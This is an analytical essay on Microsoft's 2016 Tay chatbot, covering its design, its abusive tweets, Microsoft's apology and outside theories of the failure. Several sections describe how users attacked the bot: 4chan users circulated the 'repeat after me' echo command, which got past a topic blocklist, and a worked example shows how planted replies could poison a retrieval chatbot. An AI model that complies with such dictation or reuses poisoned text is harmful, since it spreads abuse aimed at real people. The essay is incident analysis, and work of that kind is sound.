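# Ars Technica's 2016 autopsy of Microsoft's Tay chatbot

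## What Tay was and how it failed

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released to the American public on 23 March 2016, mainly on Twitter (now X). Within hours it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, published an apology on 25 March, and a day later Peter Bright of the technology site Ars Technica published an article on what had gone wrong. Reporters recorded the events in some detail, but how the abuse got into Tay's posts is harder to establish because Microsoft disclosed little about how the program worked.

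Microsoft's Technology and Research group built Tay with the Bing search team. Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) reproduces parts of the bot's website, where Microsoft presented Tay as research on "conversational understanding" and said it was aimed at Americans aged 18 to 24, the main users of mobile chat services in the US. People could chat with Tay on Twitter and on two messaging apps, Kik and Microsoft's GroupMe. It also had profiles on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*.

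Tay had the persona of a young American woman who used slang and emojis. According to *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), a study of how people on Twitter reacted to Tay, the bot could chat, tell jokes, give horoscopes and play games such as Two Truths and a Lie. Users could also send it a selfie and get back what Microsoft billed as "fun but honest comments". A Microsoft researcher on the project described it as "really designed to be entertainment".

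### What is known of the design

"The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets," Microsoft wrote on the website, adding that this would make the experience more personal. "Smarter" could mean that the chatbot remembers facts about a person and uses them in later conversations with that person, or that it takes in what one person writes and then talks differently to everybody.

Most of the launch-day material supports the modest reading. CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* reported that Tay kept track of a user's nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status, and that Microsoft might keep anonymised conversations for up to a year. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the bot would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. Walker (2016), writing in the magazine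 Reason, quotes one of Tay's developers, who told BuzzFeed that the bot got smarter "in terms of how she can speak to you". A day later, with the abuse in the news, Microsoft said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", and that these reflected the kinds of interaction some people were having with it. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a bot that only remembered details about its users.

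The more ambitious kind of learning is called online learning, which means changing a system's behaviour from new conversations while it is in use. Training data is the text developers use to build a system before its release. Microsoft named two sources it used to build Tay at that earlier stage. The main one was anonymised public data, which the team said it had "modeled, cleaned and filtered". The other was "editorial", meaning material written by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Vanian noted that Microsoft gave no details of its AI techniques, and the company declined to tell the broadcaster NPR how it had written the algorithm.

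The best clue to the rest is XiaoIce, a chatbot Microsoft had run in China since 2014 on social networks such as Weibo and WeChat. It was very popular, though reports on Tay's launch and failure put its users at anywhere from 15 million (Vanian) to 40 million (NPR). Neff and Nagy state that Microsoft built Tay on the technology behind XiaoIce. The designers of both bots deliberately made them somewhat unpredictable and opinionated because they thought people would find a purely efficient conversation partner dull.

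XiaoIce was a retrieval-based chatbot that answered by searching stored conversations and ranking possible replies. Yongdong Wang, who ran the Microsoft group responsible for it, explained the idea in Nautilus' *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* (2016), two months before Tay's release. He argued that seven billion people will not give seven billion different responses to the same remark, so when two people chat, a similar conversation may well have taken place already and the software only has to find it. Wang wrote that XiaoIce's known scenarios covered 51 percent of common human conversations, and that 26 percent of the data in its core chat software came from its own exchanges with users.

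Microsoft's engineers later described the mechanism in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018). XiaoIce used a database of messages paired with replies, collected from social networks, forums and its own chats. When a user wrote something, the software first filled in the context, for example by replacing "him" with the name of the singer under discussion. It then searched the database for up to 400 candidate replies. A ranking program scored each one on how well it fit the message, the conversation so far and XiaoIce's character, and the software picked at random among those above a set score. To comment on pictures, the software similarly looked for similar images from social networks and reused the comments people had attached to them. By 2018 XiaoIce also had a neural network that composed new replies, but 70 percent of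 its responses came from its own past conversations.

If the search found nothing valid, or if the user's message had improper content, XiaoIce gave a reply that Microsoft had prepared. A topic blocklist works similarly, as a list of subjects on which a chatbot gives only prepared, safe answers, whatever the search finds.

A retrieval-based chatbot can learn by adding new conversations to its store, so that a sentence one user types today can become a reply to someone else tomorrow. It is uncertain whether Tay did this. Neff and Nagy write that XiaoIce and Tay could both store conversation scenarios, search them and use them to rank possible answers. But they rely for the mechanism on Wang's essay, which was published before Tay's release, and they say that explaining Tay's inner workings was not their goal. Wang does not say how long a new conversation took to enter XiaoIce's store, and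 that delay matters a good deal for a bot that ran for 16 hours. Zhou and colleagues describe a system from two years later, in which engineers removed inappropriate content from the database before the chatbot could use it. It is unclear whether Tay had an equivalent.

In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) use the broader term "learning software" for any software that changes its program in response to its interactions. Ordinary software stays fixed after release, so its developers can trace a fault back to the code. Learning software keeps changing as it runs, typically through a neural network, and Miller and colleagues argue that its developers are unlikely to understand it in the same way. They treat Tay as an example, but the label fits a little loosely if Tay was mostly a search over stored conversations, since the store could grow while the program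 that searched it stayed the same.

Two more terms describe ways users can get a chatbot to post abuse. An echo command, such as "repeat after me", makes a chatbot post the words that follow it. The bot need not learn anything from this, and may behave exactly as before with the next person. Data poisoning means feeding a system chosen text so that it later behaves as the attacker wants towards other people. It works only if the system takes in that text and uses it again. The resulting tweets can look identical to someone reading them on Twitter.

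### From launch to withdrawal

Tay's first tweet, sent on the morning of Wednesday 23 March, read "hellooooooo world!!!", with a picture of the globe in place of one letter. The early posts were harmless, if odd. In one, Tay wrote that "humans are super cool", as Nextgov's *Microsoft's Chatbot Became a Racist Jerk After Less Than a Day* (2016) reported. When a user asked who had created it, Tay replied "a team of scientists in a Microsoft lab", then compared them to parents in a follow-up. Vanian, whose article appeared that afternoon, also saw the bot say it liked marijuana.

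Tay's conversation was uneven. NPR's reporter, who belonged to the target age group, found talking to Tay futile, and at one point Tay asked whether "Gluten Free" was a human religion. Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* was more favorable and judged most of the inoffensive tweets funny, though confusing and often off topic.

Tay's account began posting abuse the same day, including Holocaust denial, praise of Hitler and attacks on feminists. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, reported that it also posted a sexist insult against Zoe Quinn, a game developer who had already faced a great deal of online harassment. One tweet began with "Bush did 9/11" and then directed a racist insult at the sitting president. Neff and Nagy describe another that called the Moon landings a hoax, and an exchange in which Tay gave a white supremacist slogan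 at a user's request. Users also used the picture feature to elicit inappropriate comments about Hitler. Only some of the abusive posts were responses to an echo command.

Shortly after midnight on Thursday 24 March, Tay's account signed off with "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx", which fits the 16 hours that Neff and Nagy give for its time online. Later that morning Microsoft was deleting many of the most offensive tweets, as The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reported, and Quartz found that Microsoft had also blocked users who had provoked them. The company told Quartz that it had become aware of "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" and had taken Tay offline to make adjustments.

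Because of the deletions, anyone who studies the abuse now has to rely heavily on copies that users and journalists happened to make. Screenshots of many of the tweets kept circulating, but a Microsoft spokesperson declined to confirm to Quartz that any were genuine.

The Verge counted more than 96,000 tweets on 24 March, while Neff and Nagy give about 93,000 as of the end of April. Microsoft deleted tweets between those dates, which probably explains the lower total, but the account also posted a new burst, so the two figures cannot be reconciled exactly. Either one works out at roughly 100 tweets a minute over 16 hours, far more than one person could have checked as they appeared. Neither count separates abusive tweets from harmless ones, so the share of abuse in Tay's output is unknown.

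### The accidental return

Tay came back by mistake a week later, early on Wednesday 30 March, and was soon repeatedly tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest..." Meyer (2016), in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously*, reported that it posted several tweets a second for long enough to take over the feeds of more than 200,000 followers.

Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* guessed that the message was an automatic response to people who wrote to Tay too often. International Business Times' *TayandYou Twitter Bot* noted that Tay was putting its own account name at the start of each reply, which on Twitter addresses the tweet to that account. Each reply would therefore have reached Tay as another message sent too soon and triggered the same reply again.

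If that is right, the loop was an ordinary programming fault that didn't depend on anything users had taught Tay. Journalists also picked out a tweet from that morning about smoking marijuana in front of the police. The tweet more likely came from the persona Microsoft had designed than from damage during the first outing, because Vanian had reported the bot making the same sort of joke on launch day, in an article that mentioned no abuse.

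Microsoft said it had "inadvertently activated" the bot on Twitter during testing, and it made the account private. Snopes noted that by 31 March the public could no longer see Tay's tweets.

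## What the Ars Technica article and Microsoft's apology say

*Learning from Tay's introduction*, a blog post of about 500 words by Peter Lee, is Microsoft's apology and its main public explanation of the failure. It was published on 25 March 2016. Peter Bright's article in Ars Technica discussed in more detail how the bot might have worked. This account of Bright's article is based on what other writers quoted from it or attributed to it, so some of his reasoning is probably missing.

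### Lee's apology

Lee apologised for Tay's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" and wrote that they did not reflect what Microsoft stood for or how it had designed Tay. He said the company would look to bring the bot back only when it was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent. Tay returned by accident five days later. Lee also wrote that XiaoIce's success in China had led him and his colleagues to wonder whether a similar bot would appeal to people in "a radically different cultural environment", and that Tay was their first attempt to find out.

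According to Lee, the developers had "implemented a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. He gave no results and did not say what the filters blocked, how many people took part in the studies or whether any tester had played a hostile user. He said the stress tests aimed to make conversation with Tay "a positive experience". A chatbot could easily meet that aim and still do badly in a test of what a determined group could make it say.

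Two years later, Eric Horvitz, a managing director of research at Microsoft, gave a less flattering account in *Unmasking A.I.'s Bias Problem* (Vanian, 2018). He said "we didn't plan for how it was going to perform" in the open world. When he asked his senior language-processing staff what had gone wrong, they quickly concluded that the developers had overlooked basic practices for chatbots. Vanian reported that simpler programs usually had a list of offensive words to block, but nothing limited the kind of data Tay could absorb.

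Both accounts could be true if Microsoft filtered the text it built Tay from and some sensitive subjects, but not what users typed after the release. Even so, "we didn't plan" is hard to reconcile with Lee's picture of careful preparation. Horvitz had the benefit of hindsight, and by 2018 the company liked to present Tay as a lesson learned. But he was admitting to a failure by his own employer, which makes his account more believable than Lee's.

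Lee wrote that Tay failed because "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". The day before, Microsoft had used the milder phrase "coordinated effort". "Attack" and "vulnerability" are computer security terms, and they suggest a specific defect that somebody found and engineers can repair. Lee offered no evidence of coordination, though reporters found some. Neff and Nagy cite an account of 4chan and 8chan users who shared screenshots of their chats with Tay and told one another how to make it repeat racist statements.

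Lee admitted that Microsoft had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack" despite preparing for many other kinds of abuse. He said staff were working on the vulnerability but did not say what it was. The blogger Patrick Durusau pointed this out the same day in *"Not Understanding" was Tay's Vulnerability?* (2016), and the BBC's *Tay* also noted that Lee had not elaborated.

Durusau found a possible answer in Business Insider, where Rob Price had written that the vulnerability was Tay's failure to understand what it was talking about. If so, Durusau argued, Microsoft could not really repair it. Nobody was about to give Tay understanding, so the company could only write rules to stop it from imitating certain kinds of speech. A narrow fault, such as an echo command that nobody had thought to restrict, might be quick to fix, but a lack of understanding would leave every later version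 open to similar treatment. Lee's phrase "specific vulnerability" suggests the narrow fault, but his post gives readers no way to check.

Lee may have had a good reason not to describe the flaw. Companies often withhold the details of a security flaw until they have fixed it, and although Tay was offline, Microsoft was still running XiaoIce and its Japanese counterpart, Rinna. If those bots had the same flaw, publishing it would have encouraged people to exploit it. That would not explain why Lee also left out the test results and how a conversation was supposed to change the program. He wrote only that Microsoft expected to learn more from wider use and the AI "to get better and better".

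"We take full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time," Lee wrote. That covers Microsoft's failure to foresee the attack, but not the decisions that exposed the bot to it. Lee called Twitter "the logical place" to reach a massive group of users without mentioning its reputation for harassment, and he did not name any of the people Tay had insulted. Neff and Nagy read the post as blaming users for the bot's behaviour. That is a little harsh, since Lee did accept some responsibility, but he attributed the damage to the attackers and faulted Microsoft only for not expecting them.

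Lee ended the post by arguing that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people", so the difficulties are as much social as technical. He wrote that developers cannot predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, so they have to improve AI with many people, often in public. He also wanted Microsoft to do this without offending anyone. Those two aims conflict in a case like Tay's, where the mistakes to learn from were offensive tweets that the public had already read. Critics later disputed whether a company should test on the public at all.

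### Bright's account of the cause

Bright was more open about what outsiders did not know. Many of Tay's worst tweets were answers to the echo command "repeat after me", and he noted that it was unclear whether Microsoft had built the command in or Tay had learned it from users. The tweets offer some technical evidence, but Lee could have settled the question in a sentence. If Microsoft built the command in, the "critical oversight" may have been a failure to test it for misuse before the release. But if Tay learned it from users, the fault was in how Tay learned, and blocking one phrase would not have been enough.

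*The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), a New America essay on Tay's cultural background, cites Bright's article for several further points. One is that Tay knew nothing about the Holocaust as a historical event, though it could identify the word as a noun and connect it with other words from its training data or later conversations. The essay also cites Bright on the concerted efforts of internet trolls and on Twitter's history of abuse and harassment. These citations are footnotes, so the wording is the essay's, but they indicate that Bright agreed with Lee that organised users had targeted the bot. Unlike Lee, he also drew attention to Twitter's history, which makes the attack look much easier to foresee.

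Bright's most telling observation was that Tay gave "safe, canned answers" on certain blocklisted topics, among them the killing of Eric Garner, a Black man who died in 2014 after New York police put him in a chokehold. Caroline Sinders, who tested and designed chatbot software for a living, had made the same observation on 24 March. Sinders (2016) wrote in *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design* that Microsoft had prepared responses about Garner but none for rape, domestic violence or Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in video gaming.

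A partial blocklist is evidence that Microsoft foresaw some abuse, because somebody has to pick each subject and write the prepared reply. Somebody at Microsoft must have expected users to bring up Garner's death and worried about what the bot would say on its own. A team that had planned for questions about a police killing was well placed to think of Hitler and the Holocaust, which are among the first things a prankster would try. So it is difficult to believe that nobody at Microsoft imagined users provoking the bot, though the company may well not have foreseen how many would do it at once, or by what method.

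The inference could be wrong, because staff could have added answers while Tay was running. Abby Ohlheiser of The Washington Post noticed several almost identical tweets in which Tay condemned Gamergate, and suspected that the team had begun to edit its replies during the day. That might explain why Sinders believed Tay had no prepared answer about Gamergate. Staff could have added the Garner answers in the same way. But the abuse that reporters described didn't involve Garner, so the team had little reason to add answers about him in a hurry, and Lee said that the team had prepared for many types of abuse before the release.

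Even a much longer list might not have stopped abuse that users had Tay repeat through an echo command. It is unknown whether Tay checked repeated text against its list.

### The conflicting figures for XiaoIce

Lee and Bright both compared Tay with the Chinese bot XiaoIce. Lee gave XiaoIce's success as the reason to try something similar in America, while Bright wanted to know why XiaoIce had stayed out of trouble when Tay had not. Lee wrote that some 40 million people were using XiaoIce, but Bright wrote that it had had more than 40 million conversations since late 2014 "apparently without major incident".

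Other sources give different figures for XiaoIce's users. Neff and Nagy give 20 million registered users and more than 10 billion conversations, and credit both figures to Yongdong Wang's essay in Nautilus. Wang did give the 10 billion figure, but he wrote only of "tens of millions" of users. The 20 million may be an older figure, since Tumbokon also reported over 20 million registered users in a Digital Trends article that appears to date from 2015. On the evening of Lee's apology, Vanian (2016) wrote in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that XiaoIce had 40 million followers on Weibo and chatted with 15 million of them. If that is right, Lee's 40 million "using" the bot may include many people who merely followed it. Later counts are higher, as in the survey *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018). The highest comes from a paper by Microsoft engineers, who defined an active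 user as anyone who had subscribed.

| Source | Date | Figure for XiaoIce |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbokon | about 2015 | over 20 million registered users |
| Nautilus | January 2016 | over 10 billion conversations |
| Microsoft (Lee) | 25 March 2016 | some 40 million people using it |
| Vanian | 25 March 2016 | 40 million Weibo followers, 15 million of whom chat with it |
| Bright | 26 March 2016 | over 40 million conversations |
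| Neff and Nagy | 2016 | 20 million registered users, over 10 billion conversations |
| *From Eliza to XiaoIce* | January 2018 | over 100 million unique users, over 30 billion conversation turns |
| Zhou and colleagues | December 2018 | over 660 million "active" (subscribed) users |

The word "conversation" is also ambiguous. Microsoft put the average XiaoIce session at 23 turns, where a turn is one exchange between the user and the bot. Ten billion sessions would therefore contain 230 billion turns, but *From Eliza to XiaoIce* reported only a little over 30 billion turns two years later. Wang's 10 billion were probably single exchanges, equivalent to over 400 million full conversations. That is still about ten times Bright's number, so Bright most likely mistook a count of users for a count of conversations.

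By any of these figures, XiaoIce had talked to people far more than Tay, which posted about 96,000 tweets, so fewer chances to go wrong can't explain XiaoIce's better record.

### Whether censorship protected XiaoIce

Bright's explanation was Chinese censorship. The fullest quotation from his article, in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Tay and Xiaoice have much to tell us*, describes two effects. Censors delete forbidden messages, so a user could not teach XiaoIce about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Users also hold back for fear of losing their accounts, and this restraint "may well protect the bot". Bright presented the idea as "intuitively" tempting and said that researchers were probably still working on the question.

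Vanian had also found it plausible. On the evening of 25 March, he argued that XiaoIce learned from a heavily censored web where watchdogs would probably shut trolls down, while Tay learned from the free-for-all of Twitter. GeekWire reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later described Tay in a book as a lesson in cross-cultural norms, and also in the need for stronger AI safeguards.

One difficulty is that Chinese users did abuse XiaoIce. In 2014 a newspaper journalist interviewing the bot asked why it didn't get mad when so many people mocked and insulted it. Zhou and colleagues write that Microsoft chose XiaoIce's personality by sorting millions of Chinese users according to whether their conversations contained things like swearing or bullying, which implies that many did. Political censorship evidently didn't stop users from being nasty in ordinary ways, and much of what Tay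 posted was also nasty without threatening a government.

Microsoft also protected XiaoIce itself. *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics* (Lui, 2016) reports that in November 2016 the company confirmed it had "implemented filtering on a range of topics" in the bot. Other outlets had found that XiaoIce dodged questions about Tiananmen and about a mocking nickname for President Xi Jinping. It replied to a message about toppling the Communist Party by saying that it would be stupid to answer, since the user would take a screenshot. Bright had supposed that censors would delete such messages before they had any effect, but these reached the bot and were handled by a topic blocklist or something similar. The reports date from eight months after Tay, so Microsoft may have added some of the filters in response to the scandal.

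The filters did not always work. Tencent removed XiaoIce from its messaging app QQ after the bot said its "China Dream", a slogan of Xi's, was moving to the United States. Liu, in *'My China Dream is moving to the United States'*, could not establish whether Tencent acted on its own or on government orders. The episode counts against the idea that a censored internet keeps a bot's replies acceptable to the censors. But it suggests that censorship has an indirect effect, because a company that can lose access to hundreds of millions of users over one remark has a strong reason to filter heavily.

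Neff and Nagy suggest a different explanation, that the Chinese networks XiaoIce used are "less public" than Twitter. Much of the fun in corrupting Tay came from having an audience, and a user who gets a bot to say something obscene in a private chat has to take a screenshot to show anyone. This explanation fits Wang's statement that most of XiaoIce's conversations were about private matters. But six million people had posted their conversations on social media, so users who wanted an audience could still find one.

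The best test of Bright's idea is Rinna, a version of XiaoIce. Microsoft introduced it in Japan in the summer of 2015, according to Language Log's *AI for youth* (2016). Rinna talked to people on Twitter and the messaging service Line, in a country with nothing like China's censorship. If censorship kept XiaoIce out of trouble, Rinna should have run into trouble early. But Kotaku, a video game site, found that Rinna had mostly chatted about anime, and that questions about Hitler seemed to begin only after news of Tay reached Japan.

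Rinna then did badly. Told to praise Hitler, it answered that it loved him. It agreed when users asked whether it respected him, and also when somebody asked whether it hated him. Kotaku reproduced only a handful of exchanges, and it is unclear how many people used Rinna on Twitter. Still, the bot had spent months on the same open platform as Tay without a scandal, apparently because hardly anyone had tried to cause one. Censorship may have made such attempts rarer in China, but Rinna's case suggests that a chatbot can build a clean record without censorship, and that such a record is little evidence of how the bot will respond once people start trying to provoke it.

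## What the tweets and outside analyses show about the cause

Lee never named the vulnerability, so outsiders had to infer it from the tweets. They proposed three explanations, each of which predicts something different about an offensive tweet.

If an echo command caused a tweet, the instruction to repeat should come directly before it in the same conversation, and Tay's words should match the user's. If online learning caused it, Tay should be using words that other users had taught it earlier, in a reply to someone who had not asked for them. If the training data caused it, the tweet should closely match something a person had posted before 23 March 2016. Different tweets could have different causes. There is strong evidence for the echo command and some for bad training data. Nobody outside Microsoft has produced a clear case of online learning, although most later writers give it as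 the cause.

### The surviving record

None of the outsiders who tested these explanations had Tay's code or its full logs. In April 2016 Lisa Heinz, a doctoral student at Ohio University, asked a mailing list of internet researchers whether anyone had saved the tweets, in the thread *TayTweets Dataset?* (2016). Stuart Shulman, whose company gave researchers access to old tweets, found none of Tay's own tweets from 23 and 24 March, but he did find about 122,000 by other people that mentioned the account. Heinz pointed out that screenshots and news stories favour the most inflammatory posts and cover only "a fraction of a fraction" of the total. A later collection, Honkware's *TayAITweets*, has between 1,000 and 10,000 entries of unstated origin, so it covers at most about a tenth of what Tay posted.

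These gaps affect some tests more than others. A screenshot is enough to show an echo command if it includes the previous message. Finding an older copy of a tweet requires only the tweet and a search engine. Online learning is the hardest to detect because the evidence must include two conversations, one in which someone introduced the words and a later one in which Tay repeated them.

### The echo command

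Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, published a timeline on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11:00 on Wednesday 23 March, a thread about Tay opened on /pol/, a 4chan board whose users enjoy provoking people they consider mainstream. For almost six hours they baited the bot more or less at random, and Thomas saw no sign that any of them knew how it worked. The replies amused them, but he judged that they had not corrupted Tay. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered the "repeat after me" trick by accident. Five minutes later, somebody posted instructions on /pol/, with an example showing that it worked.

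This is close to a before-and-after comparison. If Tay was learning quickly from what people typed, six hours of abuse should have affected its tweets somewhat, whereas an echo command takes effect at once. But Thomas was judging from the threads and screenshots he could find, and a bot that took in new text only every few hours would have produced the same pattern.

BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a similar comparison within one conversation. A user tried to get an antisemitic remark out of Tay, which declined to comment on such issues. The user then tried "repeat after me", and Tay repeated the remark. Whatever stopped Tay at first, presumably a topic blocklist, evidently did not apply to text it repeated.

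Thomas credited the discovery of the exploit to Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the security blog flyingpenguin. In *Repeat After Me* (2016), Ottenheimer called the command a backdoor, a way into a system that bypasses its normal checks. He compared it to a shop's card reader that still accepts the manufacturer's test cards, which somebody will eventually leak. By his account, a user told Tay to repeat, Tay agreed, the user sent something offensive and Tay posted it. The user then took a screenshot of only the last step, so that Tay seemed to have posted the remark unprompted.

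Ottenheimer wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and found the cause was "almost always dictation". He published only what he called a small, non-random sample, so nobody can check how often dictation was the cause. Journalists were more cautious. The Verge attributed "many" of the nastiest tweets to copying, and Business Insider's *Microsoft deletes racist, genocidal tweets from AI chatbot Tay* (2016) reported that users had dictated some but not all of the offensive comments. Ottenheimer quoted The Verge as reaching the same conclusion he had, but left out the next sentence, where the reporter noted that some of the weirder tweets had come unprompted.

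Bright had been unsure whether Microsoft built the command in or Tay learned it from users. Thomas argued that Microsoft built it in, because the kind of software that learns to chat does not learn to obey orders. That seems right, especially as the command worked immediately for one user after another. He guessed that it was left over from early development, when only engineers talked to the bot. If so, ordinary quality assurance should have caught it. Lee implied in his post that the problem was instead too little testing against hostile users. Thomas's explanation is less flattering to Microsoft, since testers could have noticed a leftover developer's tool without having to imagine an attacker.

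A reader's comment pointed Thomas to a possible source of the command. The reader remembered people in late-1990s chatrooms abusing bots written in AIML, a language for simple rules that pair a pattern in the user's message with a reply. The open-source chatbot ALICE uses such rules. In *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas reported that a modified copy of ALICE's 2001 rules had entries for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this". He inferred that Tay used ALICE or a similar library, and that Microsoft had added some rules against trolls but failed to remove old ones.

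This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. In the rules Thomas found, "repeat after me" does not make the bot echo the user. The modified copy told the user to stop playing word games, and the version he tried online answered with three dots. ALICE repeated text only when it followed "repeat this", and it did so immediately, while Tay, by Ottenheimer's description, first agreed and then waited for the next message.

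Microsoft could just as easily have written the command as a game. BuzzFeed News describes it as a "call and response exercise" and one of several playful functions. If so, the command was a deliberate feature, and the mistake was failing to consider what users would have Tay repeat. Ottenheimer nonetheless presented Thomas's posts as "scientific proof", although Thomas had written that he might be wrong and that he had no access to the code, the test results or Microsoft's procedures.

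### Text older than Tay

Stephen Merity, a machine learning researcher, thought the trouble began before anyone talked to the bot. In *TayAndYou*, he showed that one of Tay's witty replies duplicated a tweet from a month earlier. He expected that most of the replies that drew attention, clever or offensive, were also near-copies of older posts, and thought it "entirely possible" that Tay did no online learning.

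Tay most likely got a month-old tweet word for word from the data Microsoft had collected, so the duplicate is good evidence of where that one reply came from. But Merity didn't say how many tweets were copied, and his example was witty rather than abusive, so his claim that many of the worst tweets were old has little support. His complaint that Microsoft should have filtered its training data for anything about Hitler was stronger. He argued that Tay posted so much that users were almost certain to find any insulting reply it could give.

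Merity guessed that Tay ran on a recurrent neural network, a program that composes a reply one word at a time. Google had trained a similar one on film subtitles and help-desk chats. Such a network can reproduce whole sentences it has memorised, but a retrieval-based chatbot routinely reuses stored replies. His evidence therefore fits a search over old conversations better than it fits his guess. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay early on, also called it a search engine.

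He also pointed out that the picture feature was easy to exploit, because Tay had only a few remarks to attach to a face. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) reports that Tay captioned a Nazi leader's photo "swag alert". None of the three explanations covers this case. The remark was harmless in itself, and users made it offensive by choosing the picture.

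### Replies that nobody dictated

When a user asked "Did the Holocaust happen?", Tay answered "It was made up", The Washington Times (2016) reported. JTA's *Microsoft pulls tweeting robot after it expresses admiration for Hitler* (2016) reports that a clapping emoji followed. If Tay picked stored replies to fit the form of a question, it could have taken this one from a conversation about a celebrity rumour, although the reply looks like something a Holocaust denier had taught it. The same four words would answer almost any question about whether something happened.

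The other well-known case is harder to explain. During an ordinary conversation, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) cited the reply as evidence that not all the terrible replies were repetitions on command. IEEE Spectrum's retrospective, *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), went further and gave it as an example of how Tay had "internalized" the trolls' language.

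Thomas looked up a saved copy of the conversation and agreed that there was no echo command. He thought Tay had recombined the tweet from a large body of text, linking Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism without understanding any of them. He noted that the same pattern could have produced a sentence about Gervais learning religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. Readers tend to overlook that sort of mistake when the result is short and harmless.

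IEEE Spectrum's reading needs evidence that a user had sent Tay something similar beforehand. The muddled remark about the origin of atheism doesn't much resemble the slogans that trolls are known to have dictated, which were about Jews, feminists and genocide. Thomas's reading also has a problem, because it requires Tay to compose sentences, which a pure search engine does not do. Tay may have retrieved the whole line from its stored text, since Gervais is a well-known atheist and people on Twitter argue about him. Merity's method of looking for an older copy could settle the matter, but none of these writers reported finding one.

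Tay also contradicted itself about Caitlyn Jenner, a former Olympic athlete who had come out as a transgender woman in 2015. When sent her former name, "Bruce Jenner", Tay called her a hero in one reply and said in another that she was not a real woman "yet she won woman of the year". The Verge reported that neither reply simply repeated the user's message. The Washington Post suggested that users' efforts to manipulate Tay had confused it. A simpler explanation is that Tay's store contained both opinions and it picked between them at random, as XiaoIce did among its best candidates. Glamour magazine had honoured Jenner in late 2015, and the second reply reads like something a person posted then, though a user could have typed it in March.

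### Whether planted text came back

In the original version of his post, Thomas wrote that text entered through the echo command became part of Tay's language system, where the bot could reuse and remix it. At 5:25 that afternoon he added that he now thought this was wrong, because after some searching he had found no evidence that Tay used the planted text again. Tay appeared to repeat the words only right after the command, and trolls then spread the result by retweeting it or posting screenshots.

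His failed search is stronger evidence if planted text would have been easy to see. In an invented example, a retrieval-based chatbot holds 100,000 replies, 20 of them on one subject, and attackers add 80 more on that subject. The attackers' replies make up less than 0.1 percent of the total, so an engineer who read 100 replies picked at random would miss all of them about 92 percent of the time. But if the bot chooses at random among the 100 replies on that subject, each user who raises it has an 80 percent chance of getting an attacker's reply, and the chance that three users in a row all avoid one is under 1 percent.

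The attack works in this example because the subject is rare. If the store had already held 2,000 replies on it, the attackers' 80 would have made up less than 4 percent, and they would have needed 8,000 to reach 80 percent. The example also assumes that the bot adds new text to its store within hours, does not filter it, and ranks it as highly as older text.

So Tay's large store of other text doesn't rule out data poisoning. But if attackers had taken over a subject like the Holocaust to that extent, ordinary users who mentioned it would have repeatedly received the planted slogans. Reporters were looking for bad tweets all day, and somebody would probably have matched one to the message that planted it. Large-scale poisoning is therefore unlikely, but Thomas, who was searching by hand after Microsoft had begun deleting tweets, could easily have missed a few cases.

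Some evidence also supports online learning. Microsoft's first statement implied it, and XiaoIce reused its own conversations. The commenter who called Tay a search engine compared its replies to a "googlebomb", in which people plant links so that Google returns what they want. If the comparison was exact, users' text got into Tay's store. But the commenter claimed to have left Microsoft Research over the direction of the project, so they may not have known how the released version worked.

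Thomas did not deny that persistent trolling can corrupt a chatbot. He quoted a developer whose bot had turned "casually racist" a day or two after going live. The developer used the logs to trace its hostility towards Asian people to one user. Months later, the bot still occasionally said something racist. Only Microsoft had the logs needed to make the same check on Tay.

### How learning became the accepted explanation

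MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists the case as "Tay Poisoning" in *ATLAS* (2020), its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to the entry, Tay trained on its conversations, and 4chan users skewed this data towards racist language by using "repeat after me". Tay then repeated such language unprompted "during interactions with innocent users". Thomas had proposed essentially the same mechanism and withdrawn it the same day.

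The entry has little evidence behind it. An early version, on the catalogue's *Case Studies Page*, stated that attackers had poisoned Tay's training data, but its only source was Lee's apology, in which he does not say this. The current entry has four references, including the IEEE Spectrum article. Its claim about innocent users closely resembles that article's account of a user who "innocently" asked about Gervais, so the claim may well rest on that one ambiguous tweet. MITRE names Microsoft as the reporter of the incident, and Microsoft could have known from its logs what had happened, but the entry cites no logs and gives no example of Tay later repeating a planted phrase.

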